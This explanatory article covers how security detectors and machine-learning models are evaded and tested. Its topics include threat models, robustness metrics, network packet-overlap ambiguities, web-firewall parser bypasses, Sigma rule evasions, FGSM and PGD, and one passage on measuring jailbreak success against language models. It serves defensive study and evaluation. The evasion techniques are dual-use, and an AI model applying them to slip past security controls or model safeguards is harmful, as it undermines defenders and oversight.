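# How Security Detectors and Machine-Learning Models Withstand Manipulated Inputs, and How They Are Tested

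## What does it mean for a detector to be robust to manipulated input?

A detector is any system that labels an input as harmful or harmless, such as a spam filter, a malware scanner, an intrusion detector (a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack) or a filter around a language model. Unlike most measuring instruments, detectors face opponents who want them to be wrong and can keep changing the input until they are. In security research, evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a detector mislabels it, while poisoning means tampering with the data from which a model learns. A detector is robust to the extent that evasion fails. This definition is too loose to use for measurement, and researchers have made it more precise in ways that give very different numbers.

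### One rule and one score

A simple mail filter might have one written rule that blocks any message containing the phrase "claim your prize". A learned filter instead learns word weights from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Suppose training gives "prize" a weight of 2, "winner" 1.5, and "meeting", which appears mostly in legitimate mail, −1. The filter adds the weights of the words it finds and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold of 3.

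A message with "prize" and "winner" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to 2.5, which is under the threshold, so the filter lets the message through. Any human reader would still see that it is spam. The written rule is even easier to evade, because one misspelt letter breaks the match.

Two rates describe how well such a filter works on ordinary mail. The true positive rate is the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Lowering it to 2, for example, would catch the message with "meeting" in it, but would also flag every harmless message that mentions a prize.

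Because attacks are rare, a detector that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms. A University of Texas at Austin student lecture, *Intrusion Detection*, assumes that 1% of traffic is hostile and that the detector is right 90% of the time on both hostile and harmless traffic. Out of 10,000 connections, it flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 990 of the 9,900 harmless connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false positive rate is therefore what limits an intrusion detector. A robustness figure needs to be reported with a false positive rate, because a detector that flags everything would catch every manipulated attack but be unusable.

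### Two histories of one problem

Intrusion detectors in the 1990s mostly compared traffic with written patterns. Descriptions of how to evade them were circulating by 1997, and in 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham published a technical report on traffic that a detector and the receiving computer interpret differently.

Spam detectors were among the first security applications of machine learning and so the first to come under attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the earliest research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could fool a filter that adds up word weights, while leaving the message almost as readable. Attackers needed the fewest changes if they altered the words with the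 largest weights first. Defenders responded by training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer had to change more words. Meanwhile, from 2005, actual spammers put their text inside images. Defenders began extracting the text, and spammers then covered the images with noise.

Many people then hoped that models more complex than a weighted sum would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov used such a model to detect malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious examples. Biggio and Roli explain that this figure was misleading because the attack suited simple linear models and was too weak for this one. Biggio's group wrote an attack that followed the slope of the model's score, and it also evaded complex models, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that PDF detectors of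 this kind were vulnerable.

At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues reached the same result while studying what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected visible changes to the object or its background. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the two discoveries as independent. This separation led to duplicated work. According to Biggio and Roli, later research on deep networks rediscovered things that spam and malware researchers already knew. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, still find it necessary to correct the belief that the field began in 2014.

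Network security researchers and machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem separately. A detector checks a proxy for harm, such as a byte pattern or a sum of word weights, and an attacker can change the proxy without removing the harm.

### The threat model

Šrndić and Laskov's 0.025% was a valid measurement of one attack, but very weak evidence about the detector, because nothing connected the attack to what a capable opponent could do. A threat model makes that connection by stating which attackers the detector should withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. Their threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities into the changes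 the attacker may make and the budget for finding them.

Defining robustness starts with the attacker's goal. For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) separates untargeted attacks, which aim at any wrong label, from targeted ones, which aim at a particular label. For security detectors, the error that usually matters is harmful input passing as harmless. An attacker might also want the opposite, for instance to make a mail filter block a company's legitimate invoices, but those errors should be counted separately.

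The changes an attacker may make depend heavily on the kind of input. With images, researchers commonly set a distance ε and allow any altered image within it. In one popular version, no pixel may change by more than ε. With malware, the size of the change hardly matters, but the program must still run and do its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-distance model is highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it as an exercise because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. That inference is weaker for files and network traffic, because many small numerical changes don't correspond to any file or traffic an attacker could build.

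An attacker's budget covers the number of queries they can send to the detector and the computation available to them, as Tekeste and colleagues note. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence is not more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A limit on queries is more meaningful than a limit on computation, at least where the defender can count queries and enforce the limit.

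That leaves knowledge, which comes in grades. The toy mail filter shows what each is worth:

- **Full internals (white-box).** The attacker reads the weights and sees at once that "meeting" lowers the score.
- **Scores.** The attacker sends the message with and without a word and subtracts one score from the other, which recovers the weight at the price of two queries.
- **Labels only.** The attacker learns just "blocked" or "delivered", and a word's effect shows only when it happens to push a message across the threshold.
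- **No access.** The attacker trains a private filter on similar mail, a surrogate model, and hopes that whatever fools it will fool the real one.

The second, third and fourth grades all count as black-box access, and writers use the term loosely, so a reader should check which grade a result refers to. Biggio and Roli add that even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows a little. Someone attacking a malware scanner knows that it scans malware, and must have some idea of which properties of a file it examines, since changing any other property has no effect.

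NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks the way to test against the worst case. The usual advice is still to test for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues borrow from cryptography the principle that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. A defender may keep a small secret, similar to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A detector that is robust against an attacker with full knowledge is also robust against attackers who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

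### The definition

With a threat model in hand, the definition is short. Let f(x) be the label that the detector gives to input x, let y be the correct label, and let P(x) be the set of all inputs into which the attacker could turn x under the permitted changes, including x itself. The detector handles x safely if

f(x′) = y for every x′ in P(x).

The robust detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that meet this condition, which requires the detector to catch every version in P(x). If the spammer may add any one of 10,000 words and the detector still blocks the message with 9,999 of them, the message counts as a failure, because the spammer will use the remaining word. Since P(x) contains the unaltered input, the robust detection rate can never exceed the clean detection rate, which is the rate on inputs that nobody has manipulated.

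Carlini and colleagues give a graded measure of robustness for learned models, rather than a test of whether any permitted change causes an error. The measure is the largest loss (a number for how wrong the model's output is) that any permitted change to an input can produce, averaged over inputs. Biggio and Roli recommend repeating the measurement with larger and larger permitted changes, which gives a curve. Two detectors' curves can cross, and the detector with better accuracy on unmanipulated inputs may be worse under attack.

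Testers cannot try every member of P(x), except in small or specially structured cases. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on evaluation software, points out that a successful attack proves the model fails on that input, but a failed attack leaves open whether another would succeed. The measured robust detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the true rate, because testers may have missed a change that evades the detector. The note also warns against reporting a separate error rate for each attack and taking the highest as the result. If ten attacks each fool the detector on a different tenth of the inputs, each shows a 10% error rate, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each input succeeds every time.

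### Random noise is a different test

Adding random disturbances and counting errors can overestimate a detector's robustness, because random trials can miss rare faults that an attacker would look for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

For learned models, the gap between random and worst-case changes has a geometric cause. An image can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per pixel value, and the model's decision as a boundary through that space. The worst-case change moves the point directly toward the boundary. A random change is spread over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of its length points that way. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as large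 as the worst-case change to flip the label, provided that the boundary does not curve too sharply. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. An attacker with only partial control can close most of that gap, since choosing freely within a random 1% of the dimensions reduces the required change to about ten times the minimum.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on ResNet-18, an image network, using a standard set of small photographs. With ordinary training, the network labelled 94.85% of unaltered test images correctly, and random noise of size 0.03 left a correct label unchanged 97.64% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of worst-case attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on manipulated images scored 99.63% under the noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack. The two networks therefore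 differed by about two percentage points on the noise test and 46 on the worst-case test.

Results on noisy inputs still give some evidence about whether a defence works. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that worst-case failures follow from the errors models make under certain kinds of random corruption, so a defence that removes worst-case failures should also reduce some of those errors. If it does not, there is reason to doubt the defence.

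### The same test, several headlines

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 1,000 unmodified harmful inputs and it catches 950. The tester then manipulates those 950 in ways the threat model allows, and 600 evade the detector. It still catches the other 350.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean detection | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Robust detection | 350 of 1,000 | 35% |
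| Attack success, among inputs first caught | 600 of 950 | 63% |
| Inputs hidden by manipulation, among all | 600 of 1,000 | 60% |
| Inputs that get through, for any reason | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| Successful attempts, if each of the 950 took 20 tries and each success came once | 600 of 19,000 | 3% |

Every line is correct, so a vendor could advertise the last and a critic could cite the second to last. The 60%, 63% and 65% figures differ in how they count the 50 inputs that the detector missed from the start, which the attacker doesn't need to manipulate. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the original input must first be classified correctly. In one table from Zhang and colleagues, the 97.64% figure under noise covers only the images that the network first got right, while the AutoAttack figure covers all of them. If the noise figure also covered all images, with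 initial errors counted as failures, it would be about 92.6%.

Ranking detectors by attack success rate can put the worse one first. Suppose a second detector catches only 500 of the same 1,000 harmful inputs, and manipulation then hides 200 of those 500. Its attack success rate is 40%, compared with 63% for the first detector, but it lets through 700 harmful inputs, compared with 650. Attack success rate measures how much of the damage is due to manipulation, but robust detection is the more useful main measure for somebody running a detector.

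The number of tries affects a measured success rate as much as the denominator does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of jailbreaks, which are manipulations that get a language model to comply with a request it should refuse. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison that credited a new method with 89% success and an older one with 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and the older one on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave one model unaltered requests 50 times each and counted a success on 83% of the requests. That is close to the 88% an earlier study reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though the two studies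 used different judges.

The program that decides whether an attack succeeded, called the judge, is itself a detector with true and false positive rates, so its errors affect the measured success rate. Suppose attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to show that two equally vulnerable systems can appear 14 percentage points apart.

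Even carefully counted success rates can't be meaningfully compared when the attackers have different goals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, gives the example of a hidden trigger planted during training to force a chosen action and a printed patch that makes the machine do its task badly. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

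## How do inputs get past detectors made of written rules?

Many inputs get past a written rule because it covers less than the behaviour its author wanted to stop. For example, one misspelt letter defeats a mail rule that looks for "claim your prize". Other inputs get past even a correct rule, and rewriting it cannot stop them, because the detector applies the rule to one version of the input while the protected computer acts on another.

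### One message, two readings

A network intrusion detector usually watches a copy of the traffic and compares it with written patterns, called signatures. An attack does its harm on the computer that receives the original traffic, so the detector has to predict how that computer will interpret it. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) described two ways to make this prediction fail.

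Suppose a signature matches the word DANGER, and an attacker sends the word one letter per packet (a unit of network data). In an insertion attack, the attacker adds a packet containing X, with a defect that makes the receiving computer discard it. If the detector doesn't check for that defect, it reads DANXGER and finds no match, while the computer reads DANGER. In an evasion attack, in a narrower sense than is common today, the detector wrongly discards a packet that the computer accepts. For example, if the detector rejects the packet containing G because of a flaw that the computer tolerates, it reads DANER.

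Insertion exploits a detector that is more lenient than the computer it protects, and evasion exploits one that is stricter. Tightening the detector's checks therefore reduces insertion but allows more evasion. Preventing both would require the detector to be exactly as strict as the computer, but a detector usually protects many computers running different software.

Some mismatches are ordinary bugs. Packets carry a checksum, a number that lets the receiver notice transmission errors, and a detector that doesn't verify checksums only needs to start doing so. Other mismatches depend on facts that are not in the packet. Every packet has a limit on how many routers may forward it, and an attacker can set the limit so that a packet reaches the detector but expires before it reaches the computer. The detector needs a reliable map of the network to spot this. A computer that has run out of memory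 also drops packets it would normally accept, and the detector has no easy way to know. Ptacek and Newsham call such cases ambiguous because the detector cannot resolve them without a second source of information. They tested four of the most popular intrusion detectors on the market, and all four were vulnerable to insertion, evasion and attacks that overload or crash the detector.

### Overlapping pieces

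One of these ambiguities has lasted more than 25 years. Networks split long messages into pieces and mark each piece with its position so the receiver can put them back together. Two pieces can cover the same position, most often because the sender has retransmitted something, and they can contain different data there.

Suppose the first piece to arrive has DANG for positions 1 to 4, and the second has CER for positions 4 to 6, so the two have different letters at position 4. A computer that keeps the older data reads DANGER, and one that keeps the newer data reads DANCER. If the computer keeps the older data and the detector keeps the newer, the detector misses the attack. If it's the other way around, the detector raises an alert about a word that the computer never read. An attacker can use that to waste analysts' time, or to feed the detector content that triggers a bug in it.

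In Ptacek and Newsham's tests, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data when data overlapped, while Linux and several other systems kept the newer data in some positions. The standards for TCP and IPv4, two of the internet's basic protocols, neither forbid overlaps nor state which data to prefer, though the 2017 standard for IPv6, the successor to IPv4, forbids them. Suricata and Snort, two widely used intrusion detectors, therefore let administrators assign a reassembly policy to each protected computer. Those policies are based on operating-system tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007.

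Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, checked whether the policies still match current systems. To be sure of covering every kind of overlap, they used Allen's interval algebra, a scheme from 1983 that lists the ways in which two intervals can lie relative to each other. There are 13. In four of them the intervals share nothing, because one lies wholly before the other, with or without a gap. The other nine are overlaps:

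- The two pieces may cover exactly the same positions.
- The first piece may begin earlier than the second and end inside it, as DANG and CER do.
- Both may begin together, with the first ending sooner.
- Both may end together, with the first beginning later.
- The first may lie strictly inside the second.

Each arrangement except the exact match has a mirror image in which the two pieces swap roles, which brings the total to nine.

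The team sent all nine overlaps to recent versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and the BSD systems over IPv4, IPv6 and TCP, and then to the detectors Suricata, Snort and Zeek. Four operating system families and three protocols give 12 reassembly policies to compare with each detector. The middle column below shows for how many policies the detector reassembled at least one overlap differently from the operating system. The last column, tallied from the team's breakdown by operating system, shows for how many policies such a difference could hide an attack.

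| Detector | Policies that disagreed | Policies in which an attack could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Snort | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Zeek | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The two columns differ because, in many of the disagreements, the operating system discards the overlapping pieces while the detector reassembles them. An attacker can then plant false content in what the detector reads, but can't deliver anything to the computer that way. The figures of 9 and 6 are accurate, but they overstate how often Suricata and Snort would miss an attack. Zeek does worse because it has no setting for matching the protected computer. Still, attackers choose which overlap to send, so they need only one exploitable disagreement to get past a detector.

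Part of the problem is that some detector rules are out of date. Windows and Linux have changed how they treat overlapping IPv4 pieces. Their TCP behaviour has barely changed since 2007, and Suricata and Snort each disagreed with them on only one of 36 TCP cases. The operating systems' treatment of an overlap can also depend on the pieces around it. Aubard and colleagues found that Windows and Linux handled six of the nine IPv4 overlaps differently when other overlapping pieces were present than when the overlap was tested alone.

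The attack has practical limits. The attacker must find out which operating system the target runs, although tools exist for that. The content must be unencrypted. If the detector and the target each read a different version of it, the harmless version must also be valid input, or it may cause errors that attract attention. Some devices along the route drop or reassemble the pieces before they arrive.

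### Three pieces are harder than two

When a third overlapping piece arrives, Suricata and Snort compare it with the earlier pieces one at a time and apply the policy for two pieces each time. *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes PYROLYSE, the tool the same team used to test this shortcut. Three pieces can be arranged in 409 ways. The table shows how many of these each detector, set to the matching policy, handled differently from the operating system over TCP.

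| Operating system | Suricata, two pieces | Suricata, three pieces | Snort, two pieces | Snort, three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Debian 12 (Linux) | 0 | 21 | 0 | 15 |
| OpenBSD 7.6 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 42 |
| Solaris 11.4 | 1 | 40 | 1 | 36 |

A detector could therefore pass every two-piece test for Debian and still misread 15 or 21 of the three-piece arrangements.

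A detector and a Linux computer can read the same pieces of data differently, and one cause is a memory-saving step in Linux. For example, DANGER might be sent in three pieces: DAN for positions 1 to 3, G for position 4, and then CER for positions 4 to 6. In the two-piece tests, Debian kept the newer data when both pieces began at the same position and the newer one was longer. A detector that follows this policy lets CER overwrite G and reads DANCER. But Linux appears to merge adjoining pieces while they wait in a queue, so DAN and G become DANG before CER arrives. DANG begins earlier than CER, and Debian keeps the older data in that kind of overlap, so the computer reads DANGER.

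Aubard and colleagues tried to predict the three-piece results by adding steps like merging to the two-piece policies. This worked completely for 25 of 61 implementations, counting each protocol separately. They also found eight bugs in the software. For example, in some three-piece cases, Suricata and Snort left a hole in the reassembled data where no signature could match. They recommend that detectors keep the two-piece policies but raise an alert whenever more than two pieces overlap. Nobody knows how many false alerts that would cause, because the most recent study they found of overlaps in real traffic dates from 2008.

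### Web firewalls and differential fuzzing

Web requests can be interpreted in even more conflicting ways. A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website. The website's framework, such as Flask or Express, then unpacks the request for the site's own code. The firewall and the framework usually parse the request with different software.

Part of a form upload can escape a firewall's inspection if the firewall and the web framework divide the upload differently. The body of the request consists of sections separated by a marker, which the sender chooses and specifies in the header. Suppose a header specifies two markers, one in the usual notation and one in an old notation that few senders use. A firewall that recognises only the usual notation uses the first marker to divide the body and ignores anything outside those sections. A framework that gives priority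 to the old notation uses the second marker, and finds a section that the firewall never inspected.

In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for such disagreements automatically using differential fuzzing, which generates many slightly odd inputs, gives each one to two systems, and records where the results differ. They began with valid requests containing a simple attack that all the firewalls blocked. The fuzzer then altered other parts of each request, leaving the attack unchanged, for instance by adding stray characters to a header or removing a line break. A small test application behind each firewall recorded what the framework had extracted.

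A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the framework recovered the attack text. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have been wrongly counted as bypasses, because firewalls let through many malformed requests that no framework can read.

The fuzzer sent 373,670 requests to five firewalls with default settings and six frameworks, or seven if Node.js's built-in web module counts separately from Express. After the team removed duplicates and any alterations that had not contributed to a bypass, 1,207 bypasses remained: 557 in requests using JSON, a common format for structured data, 351 in multipart forms like the one above, and 299 in XML, another data format. They fall into 24 classes. The total counts each pair of firewall and framework separately, so one trick can appear several times. Dividing 1,207 by 373,670 gives 0.3%,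 but this doesn't measure an attacker's success rate, because the fuzzer altered requests more or less blindly and an attacker can reuse whatever worked.

The paper is inconsistent about which firewalls failed. Its abstract lists Amazon's AWS firewall among five with confirmed bypasses, but its table of tested firewalls marks AWS as not bypassed, a later passage reports no successful bypasses against AWS, and AWS is missing from the vendors' responses to the findings. The evidence therefore supports bypasses of four firewalls: Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity. The AWS result suggests that careful parsing can withstand this kind of search, at least for the requests the fuzzer generated.

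An attacker can send a request in a format that a website doesn't normally expect. Akhavani and colleagues took the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and resubmitted requests to the rest in a different format. More than 90% of those sites accepted a multipart form instead of the simpler encoding that most of them used. A firewall therefore has to parse every format the framework accepts, including formats the site's own pages never send. The sample was small and covered only one kind of page, so the exact percentage may not hold for the web as a whole.

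### Removing the ambiguity

When a detector and the computer it protects may interpret the same traffic differently, one remedy is to give the detector the information it lacks, as the reassembly policies in Suricata and Snort do. Shankar and Paxson proposed in 2003 to collect that information by probing the protected computers. Somebody has to update the records as addresses change and repeat the tests when operating systems change. Aubard and colleagues suspect that most organisations leave the default policy in place. In the PYROLYSE tests, Snort with its default policy reassembled traffic differently from recent Debian systems in 66% of the IPv4 cases.

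With normalisation, the detector doesn't need to know how each computer behaves. A device in the path of the traffic rewrites every message so that it can be read in only one way, and both the detector and the computer receive the rewritten version. For the overlapping pieces DANG and CER, a normaliser could discard the second version of position 4 and forward the rest. The computer never receives the conflicting versions, so it doesn't matter which one it would have kept. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed normalising network traffic for intrusion detection in 2001.

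A normaliser must sit in the path of the traffic, whereas an ordinary intrusion detector watches a copy. Ptacek and Newsham point out that a passive detector "fails open", meaning that if it crashes, the network keeps running without protection. When a normaliser crashes, the operator has to choose between losing the connection and letting unchecked traffic through. A normaliser can also break legitimate software that relies on unusual protocol features.

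Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer for web requests. It reads multipart forms with a strict parser generated from the formal grammar in the internet standards, and rejects any request that does not fit that grammar. It stores only the necessary parts of an accepted request, in a data structure that has no place for malformed or obsolete elements, and writes a new request from that structure. This goes further than searching for known tricks, because the firewall never receives the sender's original formatting.

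The team tested HTTP-Normalizer on 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall, covering all 12 classes of multipart bypass. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted a set of valid forms from the test suites of three software projects. The results are encouraging for a prototype, but HTTP-Normalizer handles only multipart forms, and 856 of the 1,207 bypasses used JSON or XML.

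The test was also static, since all 63 requests came from a search run without the normaliser in place. The team chose not to fuzz the normaliser, arguing that the firewall would block any request that got through it, because that request would not be among the bypasses already found. That assumes the first search found every bypass. A new search for requests that the normaliser, the firewall and the framework interpret differently would be a much better test.

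### Rules that cover too little

Even when a detector reads an input exactly as the protected computer does, the rule may describe only one way of carrying out an attack. Large organisations collect records from all their computers in a central security information and event management (SIEM) system, which checks the records against written rules. A common source of these rules is Sigma, a public collection that volunteers maintain. Anyone can download the rules, so an attacker can test a command against them in private and adjust it until no rule matches.

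Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how easily commands can evade written rules. They examined all 292 Sigma rules that covered the starting of programs on Windows as of February 2021. For each rule, they tried to run the command it described and confirm that the rule matched. They then looked for a different command that did exactly the same thing without triggering that rule or any other.

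The researchers fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, meaning that they got around at least one of the alternatives in the rule but not all of them. Together, these make up 44% of the rules. The researchers thought evasion might be possible for a further 51 but could not confirm it, often because they did not have the relevant malware, so 44% is a minimum. Another 12 rules were broken and did not detect what they were meant to detect. Defenders can find such faults by running the attack that a rule describes, without trying to evade the rule.

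All the evasions came from five kinds of change to the command. The examples below use an invented program, `greet`, that prints a greeting.

| Change | Text in the rule | Command that matches | Equivalent command that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert characters that the program ignores | `--loud` | `greet --loud` | `greet --"loud"` |
| Substitute a synonym | `--loud` | `greet --loud` | `greet -l` |
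| Omit something unnecessary | `greet.exe` | `greet.exe --loud` | `greet --loud` |
| Reorder the options | `--loud --name` | `greet --loud --name Ann` | `greet --name Ann --loud` |
| Recode a value | `--times 10` | `greet --times 10` | `greet --times 0xA` |

In the last row, `0xA` is ten in hexadecimal. These changes take little skill, and some happen by accident. An attacker who habitually types `-l` evades a rule for `--loud` without knowing the rule exists.

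The quotation marks in the top row resemble insertion attacks on network detectors, since the rule checks characters that the program throws away. A defender can normalise these inputs too, by deleting quotation marks before matching. The other four changes are harder to undo without knowing how each program interprets its options. For example, `greet` treats `-l` and `--loud` as the same, but another program may use `-l` for something else.

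### Why not write broader rules?

Making each rule cover all the variants is difficult because their number grows quickly. Suppose `greet` takes three options, each with a long and a short name, in any order, and the program's name works with or without `.exe`. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 96 ways to write one command, before anyone adds a quotation mark or recodes a number. A flexible pattern can cover many of these, but the rule's author has to think of each kind of change and know the program well. Uetz and colleagues add that a rule covering every variation can become too complex, or too slow to run.

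A rule author could avoid the counting by matching less text, such as any command that contains `greet`. This would catch most of the variants, but also every ordinary use of the program. Many Sigma rules cover tools that administrators use every day and attackers misuse, so an attacker can often rewrite the details that separate an attack from routine work.

Harmless activity is so common that even a rule that is rarely wrong can raise many false alerts. In two weeks, the computers in the Fraunhofer team's test network produced 74,431,740 harmless records of programs starting. A rule that wrongly flagged one record in 10,000 would have raised about 7,400 false alerts, or more than 500 a day, and organisations run hundreds of rules. Nearly all of an analyst's alerts would then be false, as Axelsson's base-rate argument predicts.

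Extra conditions can reduce the false alarms a broad pattern causes. *RulePilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone stealing data by downloading many ZIP files. A typical Sigma rule matches ".zip" in a single request, so it also flags innocent downloads. A rule written for a specific SIEM product can count downloads over time and exclude known automated visitors. But each product has its own rule language, and specialists have to write and update the rules. RulePilot uses a language model to draft them from a plain description, though Wang and colleagues still want a person to check the result. Easier drafting would reduce the labour, but not the number of harmless commands that resemble attacks.

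### Learning what the rules have in common

Uetz and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and added a machine-learning model. Their system, AMIDES, looks for commands that resemble a rule without matching it. It removes quotation marks and similar characters from each command and splits the rest into words. It drops long numbers and very long strings, which are usually timestamps or identifiers, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It prepares the search text from the rules in the same way. The model then learns to distinguish the words in the rules from those in harmless commands recorded on the organisation's own network.

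Defenders who train a model on the rules themselves don't need to collect examples of attacks, and this doesn't seem to make the model less accurate. When the team trained the same kind of model on real commands that the rules had caught, that model detected about the same share of evasions.

The test used four weeks of records from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. AMIDES learned from the first two weeks and was then tested on the second two, along with 512 evasions that the team had written during the Sigma study, all of which had got past the rules. It caught 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alerts. AMIDES also gives analysts a list of the ten rules that an attacker most probably evaded, and the list included the correct rule for 95% of the detected evasions.

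Broader matching can also produce many false alerts. On this data, lowering the threshold to catch 75% of the evasions would have found 26 more, but with roughly 3,500 false alerts in two weeks, so only about one alert in ten would have been real.

Results are likely to be worse elsewhere, because the harmless records came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as PDF viewers, and included only 266 different program names. Ordinary office computers, and especially those of software developers, run a much wider range of commands, so the absence of false alerts would be harder to repeat there. Undetected attacks in the training records also weaken the model, because it learns to treat them as harmless. In the team's tests, detection fell as they mixed more evasions into the training data.

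The 70% is also not a robust detection rate, because it counts each evasion separately and an attacker needs only one that works. The team wrote at least three evasions for each evadable rule. If AMIDES had a 70% chance of catching each of three evasions independently, it would catch all three only 34% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because variants of one command resemble each other, but Uetz and colleagues do not report it.

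Nobody wrote the 512 evasions with AMIDES in mind, either. The team used what it had learned from writing them to decide which characters AMIDES should remove. The model adds up word weights, as the toy mail filter did, so an attacker could try adding words that are common in harmless commands, as long as the command still worked. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. They expect it to be difficult in practice, since an attacker gets only one chance before an alert goes off. However, both AMIDES and the Sigma rules are public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy. The attacker would still lack the target's own records of harmless activity, and so would have to guess which words are common there.

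## How are inputs computed to fool a learned model?

A learned model usually responds slightly to many properties of its input, and an attacker can change all of them at once. For example, a detector might work like the toy mail filter but have 1,000 features (numbers describing the input), each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose a harmful input scores 0.6 above the threshold. Changing one feature by 0.1 changes the score by only 0.001. But if the attacker changes all 1,000 by 0.1, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, the score falls by 1.0 and the detector lets the input through.

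*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. If each feature can change by at most ε, and the n weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of features even though the limit on each one stays the same.

In one test, a weighted-sum model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

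### Following the gradient

A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The gradient gives, for each feature, how fast the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) rises as that feature increases. Training software computes gradients to adjust a model's weights. An attacker with white-box access holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input, which takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.

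The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the toy attack to this list:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, so every feature with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε. The attacker uses the full ε because each feature has its own limit, and moving one feature less would not let another move further. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range, such as a pixel brighter than white, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

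FGSM finds the worst change within the limit for a weighted sum, but only estimates it for a neural network, because the slope at the starting point may not hold for the whole step. Suppose that increasing one feature raises the loss for the first 0.06 and lowers it after that. Because the slope is upward at the start, FGSM increases the feature by the full 0.1 and passes the point where the loss is highest.

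Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any feature outside its limits back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a pixel that starts at 0.50 might move to 0.54 and then 0.58. A third step would take it to 0.62, so the projection returns it to 0.60. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to gradient descent on the loss with its sign reversed.

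*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) compared the two methods on a small network that classified handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01.

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
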